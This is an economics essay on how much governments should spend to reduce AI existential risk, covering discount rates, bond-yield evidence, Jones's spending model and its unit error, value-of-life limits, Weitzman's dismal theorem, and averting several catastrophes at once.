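AI could also raise the discount rate by making people richer. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the Ramsey rule to an economy growing at 30 percent a year. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, the discount rate is 31 percent. A benefit of $1 billion ten years away is then worth about $67 million today, and few safety programmes with distant benefits would seem worth their cost.

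That rate suits benefits that arrive during the boom, but much mitigation produces its benefits when the boom has failed. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI raises consumption tenfold over twenty years, and a 10 percent chance that an AI disaster cuts it to half its present level. With η at 1 and no pure time preference, an extra dollar in twenty years is worth 10 cents today if the boom happens and $2 today if the disaster does.

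A hypothetical set of backup systems for power and water would provide $1 billion of benefits after the disaster and nothing otherwise, so its expected benefit is $100 million. Discounting that at the boom's growth rate of about 12 percent gives $10 million. Using the 6.4 percent rate for a guaranteed dollar, which averages over both futures, gives only $29 million. The correct value is $200 million, because the benefits arrive when people are poor.

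Chow and colleagues give a version of the Ramsey rule that allows for uncertain growth:

r = ρ + ηg − ½ η² Var(g)

The last term lowers the rate because people gain less from unexpected riches than they lose from unexpected poverty. With ρ at 1 percent, η at 1 and expected growth of 5 percent, the rate is 6 percent if growth is certain and 4 percent if growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. AI could therefore raise expected growth and still lower the discount rate on safe benefits, if it also made growth uncertain enough.

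For mitigation against small setbacks in a boom, which leave people richer than they are today, a high rate is still appropriate.

### Poor survivors and no survivors

The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers the discount rate, while the risk of extinction raises it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) makes this distinction in explaining bond prices. Safe assets still pay out after an ordinary disaster, when survivors badly need the money, but they are worthless after extinction because nobody is left to spend it.

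With η at 1, a 1 percent chance that consumption will halve over the next year lowers the discount rate by about one percentage point, for the same reason that the rare-disaster term lowers the new British rate. A 1 percent chance of extinction raises the discount rate by about one point, because it reduces the expected value of a guaranteed dollar by 1 percent.

Money would be worth nothing after extinction, so an analyst cannot use its value then to measure the benefit of preventing extinction. The benefit is the welfare of the people who go on living, which the formula u/(ρ + h) measures directly. The formula omits the growth term ηg because u is already measured in welfare, not dollars.

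Fast growth can make survival more valuable, even though it makes a distant dollar almost worthless. If yearly welfare grows at a rate γ smaller than ρ + h, the future is worth u/(ρ + h − γ). With ρ at 0.5 percent and h at 1 percent, welfare growth of 0.5 percent a year raises the value of the future from 67 to 100 years of present welfare.

### Interest rates as evidence of expected growth or doom

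If investors expected AI to make them rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would have to rise to attract money. Chow and colleagues argue that real rates therefore reflect whether investors expect one of these outcomes, but not which one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out the argument in a forum post, where they pointed to low real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably not coming within that time or markets were badly wrong.

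To test the link with growth, they used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates, and higher ten-year rates tended to precede faster growth over the following decade. They also explain why an AI boom might leave rates unchanged. New products could keep extra money just as useful to people as they get richer, or people might care mainly about their income relative to their neighbours', which a general boom would not change. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

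Long-term interest rates, however, respond only weakly to extinction risk. If investors come to believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction within thirty years, the price of a thirty-year bond should fall by about 10 percent, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not generally expect transformative AI to be imminent, but they are compatible with an extinction risk high enough to justify a great deal of mitigation.

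Real rates have since risen. The thirty-year American real yield was around 3 percent in August, close to an 18-year high (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Inflation fears explain little of the increase. The five-year Treasury yield rose 0.72 points over one month in September, and real yields accounted for 0.66 of those points (Phillips 2026, *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, credits better growth prospects (Brown and Irwin 2026, *What higher interest rates are telling us*).

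The rise in yields may, however, reflect heavy borrowing rather than growth expectations. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double their total for the whole of 2025, and that governments are borrowing heavily too. In a poll of finance experts for Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026), about 80 percent, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise.

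The ten-year US Treasury yield rose by about one percentage point between early 2026 and its peak around the start of October. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, and about 70 percent of that fifth to expected productivity, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By their estimate, expected AI productivity accounts for roughly 0.15 points of the rise. With η at 1, that corresponds to 0.15 points of extra growth a year, a tiny fraction of the 30 percent growth that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI.

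Long-term bond yields responded differently to two falls in AI share prices. The Clark Center column reports that in mid-October, doubts about AI investment led some investors to buy government bonds, and the ten-year yield fell from above 5.3 percent to 5.1 percent within a week. In early November, another sell-off left long-term yields almost unchanged. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Robin Brooks, 2026) takes this as a sign that deficits, not the AI boom, are keeping yields high. A single week is weak evidence for either explanation, especially since investors often buy government bonds when shares fall for any reason.

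Andrews and Farboodi looked for a more systematic pattern around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although on the simplest reading of the theory, good news about AI should have raised them. The fall was clear only around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of releases makes the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

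In a standard model, the average release would mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be odd for investors to respond to faster AI progress by expecting less growth or less danger, and Andrews and Farboodi treat these figures with caution.

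A change in extinction risk alone should not affect the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, because money from either is worthless after extinction. The ratio did move for long maturities, so other expectations must have changed as well.

The estimated effect also depends on which model releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a proprietary model. When the sample also included open-weight models, the cumulative effect was much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero.

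Yields on safe bonds can fall even when investors expect AI to speed up growth. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, the savers who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer and therefore save more. Caleb Maresca of New York University models such an economy (the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. An analyst who used the ordinary Ramsey rule to infer growth from that interest rate would wrongly conclude that the economy had stopped growing.

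## How much spending the value of life justifies

A government can decide how much to spend on preventing extinction by starting from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. This is more direct than starting from interest rates, which cannot determine the amount. American agencies already use this method to judge road safety and air pollution rules. They look at the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs and what shoppers pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million.

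Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the same value of life to AI risk. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's yearly output, is about $85,000 per person. If the danger lies ten to twenty years ahead, spreading the $100,000 over that period comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

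Multiplying the value of life by the risk of death gives the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. This estimate becomes doubtful once the payment approaches a person's entire income. It also doesn't show how much to spend on measures that remove only part of the risk. Jones uses a model to work that out.

### Jones's model

A typical person has income y, spends x of it on mitigation and consumes the rest, c. After T years, humanity faces a single danger of extinction, with probability p(x). If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which is worth V in wellbeing. She chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

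u(y − x) + [1 − p(x)] β V

Here u is the wellbeing she gets from consumption, and β discounts her later life by about 1 percent a year. V covers only her own remaining years, so she is entirely selfish. AI arrives whatever she does. (Jones examined how much risk to accept for faster growth in a separate 2024 paper.)

She should keep spending until the last dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −p′(x) β V

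The left side is the wellbeing she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Rearranging gives s, the share of income that should go to mitigation:

s / (1 − s) = ε × p × L

ε is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. L is the value of her remaining life in years of current consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

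For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent and an ε of 0.01, so that doubling a small budget would lower the risk by roughly a hundredth of its size:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

That is about $560 billion a year in an economy of $31 trillion. Jones offers the figure for ε only as a plausible guess.

In the full model, effectiveness depends on how much society already spends, because the first dollars do the most good:

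p(x) = p₀ [1 − φ + φe^(−ax)]

p₀ is the risk without mitigation, φ is the fraction of it that unlimited spending could remove, and a determines how fast spending removes it. At baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and the danger comes after ten years. Jones translates the baseline effectiveness into plain terms in slides from August 2025: spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is 2.

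| Assumptions | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
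| Modest concern for future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The last row adds as many future people as are alive today. Each of their lives counts for twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the fraction of that risk that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

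These results come from the March 2025 draft, and the August slides repeat the simulation figures. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), omits these results but keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. It also places the danger within "the next decade or two", while the draft placed it within the next decade.

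### Why effectiveness decides the answer

Spending nothing is optimal if even the first dollar costs more wellbeing than it protects. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

k × T × WTP < 1

k is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. WTP is willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. A 40-year-old will have about 30 years left when the danger comes, and after discounting, Jones values them at about 120 years of consumption. Half a percent of that is 0.6 years. The baseline therefore gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the optimal budget would be zero. An initial risk of 0.1 percent would also make it zero.

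The higher effectiveness of spending, ε, accounts for the whole increase in justified spending from 1.8 percent in the rough calculation to 15.8 percent in the full model. At the baseline optimum, ε is 0.275, more than 27 times its value in the rough calculation, while the risk and the value of life are both lower. Neither value of ε comes from data, because nobody has measured how safety spending changes the chance of extinction.

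The draft's baseline also has a problem with units. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, cuts risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which are the most effective, return only about 40 cents each. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or more than one and a half years' GDP in total, while people would pay only 0.6 years' GDP to eliminate all the removable risk.

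The model reaches this result because it counts the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. It treats consumption over the whole ten-year period as one unit, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Counting the cost in every year removes T from the condition for zero spending. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the optimal budget is zero. The optimal budget is also zero in every row of the table except the last, where concern for future people still justifies spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. The result of the rough calculation falls from 1.8 to 0.18 percent of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

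Large budgets can still pass the corrected test if the risk is higher. With the other baseline values unchanged, mitigation becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, optimal spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year. However, that survey question had no deadline, whereas the model puts the whole risk at the end of one decade. Spending would also be justified if reducing the risk were cheaper than the baseline assumes, and it may well be. The model assumes that the first $100 billion of safety research would lower the risk by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, which is hard to believe.

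Others have accepted the original percentages. A pseudonymous forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), uses Jones's results to argue that spending should be more than a thousand times higher (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). It converts 1 to 8 percent of American GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, although 8 percent would be over $2 trillion. The larger problem is that the thousandfold gap depends on the error in units and on Jones's assumption about how effective the spending would be.

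In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not say what the right amount of spending was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). This claim is weaker than an exact figure and easier to defend, since it requires only that some additional safety work be worth its cost.

### The Covid comparison

Jones supports his estimate with the American response to Covid-19. People stayed at home and businesses closed in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and the economy lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he argues, comparable spending on mitigation could be worthwhile.

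The comparison shows that a rich country can give up a lot of output to avoid deaths, but it is a poor guide to the right amount. Jones notes that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little sense that 4 percent was optimal. The 0.3 percent is also the risk that remained after people changed their behaviour, so judging whether the lost output was worth it requires knowing how many more people would have died otherwise.

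The calculation depends on how long the pandemic lasted. Losing 4 percent of GDP for about a year in response to a 0.3 percent risk is equivalent to 13 percent of a year's GDP for each percentage point of risk. At that rate, the figure for a 1 percent AI risk would be 1.3 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Spending 4 percent a year for a decade would be three times as much.

People also had a private reason to stay home during the pandemic, because it lowered their own chance of infection that week. A person who donates to AI safety barely changes her own risk, and most of the benefit goes to others. AI companies face the same problem. Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company keeps racing because slowing down alone would achieve little, and he suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

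The age of the victims strengthens the case for AI spending. Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, while extinction would also kill every child. Even for Covid, an earlier paper by Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated that society would pay 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. The actual loss of output was far smaller, but it did not prevent the pandemic.

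### A break-even test

Since nobody knows how effective safety spending is, it is useful to turn the calculation around and ask how effective it would have to be. Suppose the US government spends $50 billion a year for ten years to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all 340 million Americans in year ten. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. The programme breaks even when

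required cut in risk = present value of the spending / present value of the lives

At a discount rate of 3 percent, with payments at the end of each year, the spending is worth about $427 billion today and the lives about $2,530 trillion. The programme's benefits cover its costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.017 percentage points, or one in 6,000. If the initial risk were 1 percent, the programme would have to reduce it to 0.983 percent.

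| When the catastrophe would happen | Required cut at 3% | Required cut at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 0.017 points | 0.020 points |
| Year 50 | 0.055 points | 0.30 points |

For a catastrophe in year ten, the choice between the American discount rates of 3 and 7 percent hardly matters, because the higher rate reduces both the value of the lives and the cost of the later payments. For a catastrophe in year fifty, the required cut in risk is more than five times as large at 7 percent as at 3 percent.

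Other assumptions change the threshold in proportion. It doubles if a life is worth $5 million, and rises tenfold if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population. If the programme also delays useful AI products, their lost value is an added cost. On the other hand, the test includes only American deaths, although preventing extinction would save people everywhere. It also gives no weight to future generations.

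In his slides, Jones calls a budget of $100 billion a year, a third of a percent of GDP, "straightforward to justify". To be justified at a 3 percent discount rate, that spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.034 percentage points. At the effectiveness Jones assumes in his baseline, it would cut the risk by only about 0.011 points, so his claim holds only if the initial risk is higher or the measures are more effective than he assumes there.

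A threshold of 0.017 points is so small that nobody could tell whether a programme had met it. The experts in the surveys disagree about the risk by whole percentage points, and no experiment could detect a change of one in 6,000 in the chance of a unique event. A wasteful programme could pass the test if its backers simply asserted a large enough effect. Some safety research may also add to the danger by helping developers build more capable systems. The threshold is therefore most useful for comparing specific programmes, whose backers would have to explain how their work could plausibly reduce the risk by that much.

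### The case without longtermism

Much of the best-known writing on existential risk comes from longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future. Many of them argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent huge numbers of future people from living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not base policy on this argument, because many citizens reject its premise and it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that accepted it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation.

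"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. Its example is a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It assumes that the package lowers the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

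The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save, in expectation, at least 181,500 of the 330 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, that is $646 billion, well above the package's cost. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

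Those assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are worth about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. Some health care analysts use a stricter standard, approving a treatment only if it costs less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1-point cut at about $412 billion. At $50,000, it would be worth about $206 billion, too little to justify the whole package, though they believe many of the individual measures would still pass. They regard the $50,000 limit as outdated and arbitrary.

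Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so their example supports less spending on AI than its total suggests. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, which they can justify separately because pandemics as bad as Covid happen about once a century and cost trillions of dollars. There is no comparable record of AI disasters. On the cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. That is a very small reduction, but whether the spending would achieve it is still a matter of judgement.

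Their evidence for the 0.1-point effect is a thought experiment. They imagine a large set of worlds that match everything known about this one, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The thought experiment clarifies the claim but doesn't independently support it.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That is reasonable only if cheap measures can remove most of the risk, because present people would pay for those themselves. But if mitigation is as expensive as in Jones's baseline, present people would pay for none of it, and a government would spend nothing unless it cared about future generations, in which case it would spend 5 percent of GDP.

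They leave it to longtermists to persuade citizens to pay for projects that would mainly help future people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. Other countries could also share the costs. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the country itself would gain on the cautious assumptions, but it would be worthwhile for a group of nations that shared the cost.

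### What must be true for AI measures to pay

In an October 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied similar reasoning to a wider range of AI disasters. RAND describes the approach as "considering what must be true" for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson (2026) explains in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the two used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

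Officials could eventually use accident records to check whether a programme to prevent smaller disasters breaks even, which they could never do for extinction. An inspection programme that costs $1 billion a year must prevent one $10 billion accident every ten years to break even. If the accidents cost $10 million each, it must prevent a hundred a year.

Jackson expects many such accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee every way that small faults will combine. Adding AI agents to power grids and payment systems makes those systems more complex. If damaging incidents become common, measures that contain them could pay for themselves even before counting any reduction in extinction risk.

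In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would improve estimates of the damage, but a government would still need to know how much of that damage a given measure would prevent.

Restrictions on AI itself would have to reduce risk by much more to be justified. In another RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates that giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would need offsetting benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP. If those benefits were all American lives saved, valued at $10 million each, the restriction would have to lower the chance of everyone's death by roughly 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, even without discounting. The $50 billion programme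 needs a reduction less than a sixtieth as large.

Published estimates of what mitigation can achieve differ enormously:

| Work | Resources used | Assumed or modelled fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | One year of US GDP | 0.25 points, from 1% to 0.75% |
| Shulman and Thornley | Under $400 billion over ten years, for three kinds of catastrophe | At least 0.1 points |
| Gan | Extra computing power for safety research, taken from customers | 11 points, from 25% to 14% |

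Shulman and Thornley assume an effect per dollar about thirty times as large as Jones does. The last row comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models an AI company dividing its computing power among customers, safety research and work on more capable systems. Early spending on safety does the most good in the model because the knowledge it produces lowers the danger at every later stage. An 11-point fall would justify almost any budget, but Gan chose the strength of this effect to calibrate the model rather than measuring it.

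The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed were fairly hopeful about mitigation, but Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, found only limited optimism among 24 experts about legal and policy measures, whose effectiveness they consider uncertain. They see room for near-term improvement through disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws. Such measures cost little, so they could break even with a far smaller effect than the budgets in Jones's model require.

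## Why prices for small risks fail for catastrophes

Jones, Shulman and Thornley all price AI risk with the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from everyday choices about very small dangers. An AI catastrophe could instead put everyone in considerable danger at once. The usual price works for a small reduction in that danger but can be badly wrong for a large one. Even a correct price is not enough to decide how much to spend when several catastrophes threaten at the same time, or when nobody knows how likely they are.

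### Where the $10 million comes from

Wage studies compare workers in dangerous jobs, such as roofers, with similar workers in safer ones. It is hard to separate extra pay for danger from extra pay for skill or bad weather. Surveys avoid that problem by asking people what they would pay for a safer product or a cleaner street, but the respondents spend no real money. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones more on surveys.

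Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) cites estimates of $9 million to $11 million from airbags and used-car prices, but $3 million to $4 million from soldiers' decisions to re-enlist. It puts the usual range at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7.

The extra risk a roofer accepts in her job differs from the risk of a catastrophe in two ways. First, it is tiny, so the extra pay she receives for it is a small part of her income, and a dollar is worth about as much to her with that pay as without it. Second, roofers' deaths are scattered, so when one dies, her savings pass to her family and the economy continues. After human extinction, savings would be worth nothing to anyone, which is a reason to spend more of them on prevention.

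### Paying to avoid a large risk

At $10 million a life, removing a 50 percent risk of death would be worth $5 million to each person, more than most people will ever earn. Martin and Pindyck put an American's lifetime consumption at roughly $1.6 million. People cannot pay more than their wealth, even when multiplying the risk by the value of a life gives a larger figure.

Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would agree to bear a risk. Her wealth does not limit it, because someone else pays. For tiny risks it almost equals willingness to pay, but the gap widens as the risk grows. The table below shows this for a person with lifetime resources of $1.43 million, a seventh of her $10 million VSL. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is 2, and she places no value on money she leaves at death.

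| Risk of death | VSL times risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $999 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $93,000 | $109,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $590,000 | $5 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.1 million | No sum is enough |

With η at 2, even unlimited wealth would make her life only one-seventh better than it is now, so no payment could persuade her to accept a risk of death above 12.5 percent. With η at 1, more wealth can raise her wellbeing without limit, but she would still want about $1.6 billion to accept a 50 percent risk.

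The appropriate measure depends on who has the right to decide. If AI companies may build dangerous systems unless the public pays for safety, the measure is what people would pay, which is limited by what they can afford. If the companies first need the consent of everyone they endanger, it is the compensation people would demand, which could be more than any company could pay. Government budgets generally follow the first approach, although many people would think the second fairer.

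Some of these corrections lower estimates of justified spending, and others raise them. Limited wealth reduces what people would pay to remove a 1 percent risk by 7 percent, and a 5 percent risk by about a quarter. Measuring the compensation people would require to accept a risk, instead of what they would pay to remove it, raises the estimates, in some cases without limit. Estimates also rise when much of the danger will remain, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend, which economists call the "dead anyway" effect. The person in the table would pay about $172,000 to reduce a 50 percent risk to 49 percent, but $93,000 to reduce a 1 percent risk to zero.

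Martin and Pindyck conclude that adding up the VSL over large numbers of people also overstates what society would pay to save them. By their calculation, the total for the whole American population is about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years.

The break-even test for the $50 billion programme still holds despite this, although its total for American lives was just as impossible to pay. A cut in risk of 0.017 percentage points is worth about $1,700 per person, which people can afford, and the VSL is a reasonable price for a cut that small. The total would mislead only if used to price the removal of a large risk. For extinction risks around 1 percent, errors in the value of life matter much less than uncertainty about what safety spending achieves.

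### The dismal theorem

So far the worst loss has had a limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what follows if it has none. His "dismal theorem" rests on three assumptions:

- An extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so analysts must estimate the spread from limited data.
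- Nothing known in advance rules out ever larger losses.

Under these assumptions, the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar is infinite. If η is above 1, the expected loss of wellbeing is infinite too.

With η at 2, each further halving of consumption roughly doubles the loss of wellbeing. If outcomes, measured in halvings, follow a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of each further halving falls by ever larger factors (what statisticians call a thin tail), so the worst cases add almost nothing to the expected loss.

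When the spread is unknown, the analyst has to average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide. The result has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly than in a single bell curve. Suppose it falls with the fifth power of the number of halvings. Two halvings are then 32 times less likely than one, but eleven are only 1.6 times less likely than ten. The loss doubles with each halving, but from the eighth on, its probability falls by less than half, so each halving adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total has no limit.

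More data make the tail thinner but never thin enough, because extreme disasters are hardly ever observed. Weitzman guessed that there was a 1 percent chance that greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C, and called such figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Analysts of AI have even less evidence for their estimates.

Giving extinction a finite value makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and derives it from something like a VSL for civilisation. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption and η is 2, the minimum is about 1 percent of present consumption. A 1 percent chance of reaching it is then equivalent to losing one year's consumption. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the same chance is equivalent to losing ten years' consumption. But this means the expected loss depends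 on a number that nobody can observe, which Weitzman regards as the same problem in another form.

If the loss from extinction is finite and no outcome is worse, the expected loss from AI can again be calculated as probability times loss, despite the dismal theorem. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that Jones's case for large safety budgets does not depend on the theorem. The theorem also does not justify devoting unlimited resources to AI safety.

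Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover many uncertain situations. He developed this criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), using a simplified version of the problem in which the probability of ending up near a very low consumption level c shrinks in proportion to c^k. Expected wellbeing then stays finite as long as η is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, even though the tail is fat. Weitzman's tail is fatter because he applies it to the logarithm of consumption.

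Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad, because it would require society to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. He adds that an infinite expected loss does not by itself justify any policy. If no defence could stop the worst asteroids, the risk they pose would not be a reason to build a defence.

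Nordhaus found that past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough for the dismal theorem to apply. This evidence is less useful for AI because those collapses came mostly from wars and depressions. The historical record also cannot include human extinction, since nobody would have survived to record it.

MIT economist Robert Pindyck made a related criticism in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), arguing that a dollar's value cannot be infinite and that, once it is limited, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 4 times as much after consumption falls by half and 100 times as much after it falls by 90 percent. A 10 percent chance of the first disaster therefore adds 0.4 to the expected value of a future dollar, while a 1 percent chance of the second adds 1. But if a dollar can never be worth more than 20 times its value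 today, the second adds only 0.2, so the milder, more likely disaster matters more.

In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. The basic idea survives the criticism, since rare outcomes can dominate an evaluation even when every loss is finite. A 10 percent chance of losing a tenth of a year's income costs 1 percent of a year's income in expectation. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a 0.1 percent chance of losing all income forever costs more than three times as much. An analyst who left out the second possibility as too speculative would miss most of the expected loss.

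### Several catastrophes at once

Governments usually evaluate programmes to reduce the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can lead them to approve too many. Each programme may be worth its cost on its own, but paying for one leaves people poorer, so paying for the next reduces their welfare more.

In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to strike later, and each would halve consumption. With η at 2, society would give up 33 percent of its consumption, now and later, to avert one disaster if it were the only threat. If the other disaster is also coming, the figure rises to 40 percent, because people will be poorer and will need what they have left more. Society would give up 60 percent to avert both, which is less than the 80 percent reached by adding the separate figures. If averting each disaster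 costs 35 percent, the best policy is to avert only one, because after paying for the first, society would give up only 33 percent of what remains to avert the second.

In their full model, disasters strike at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule for choosing among them as "Benefits Add, Costs Multiply". With η at 2, the best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score:

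score = [1 + Σ w / (1 − w)] × Π (1 − τ)

Here w is willingness to pay to avert one catastrophe while all the others still threaten, and τ is the cost of averting it. Both are permanent shares of consumption. Σ adds up the benefits of averting each catastrophe in the set, and Π multiplies together what is left after each cost. Averting none of them gives a score of 1.

Starting with the most attractive programme and working down the list can give the wrong answer. In one example, society would be willing to pay up to 50 percent of its consumption to avert a large catastrophe and up to 37.5 percent to avert each of two smaller ones. Averting the large one costs 33 percent, and averting each smaller one costs 20 percent. The large one is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33, and averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the two smaller ones scores 1.41.

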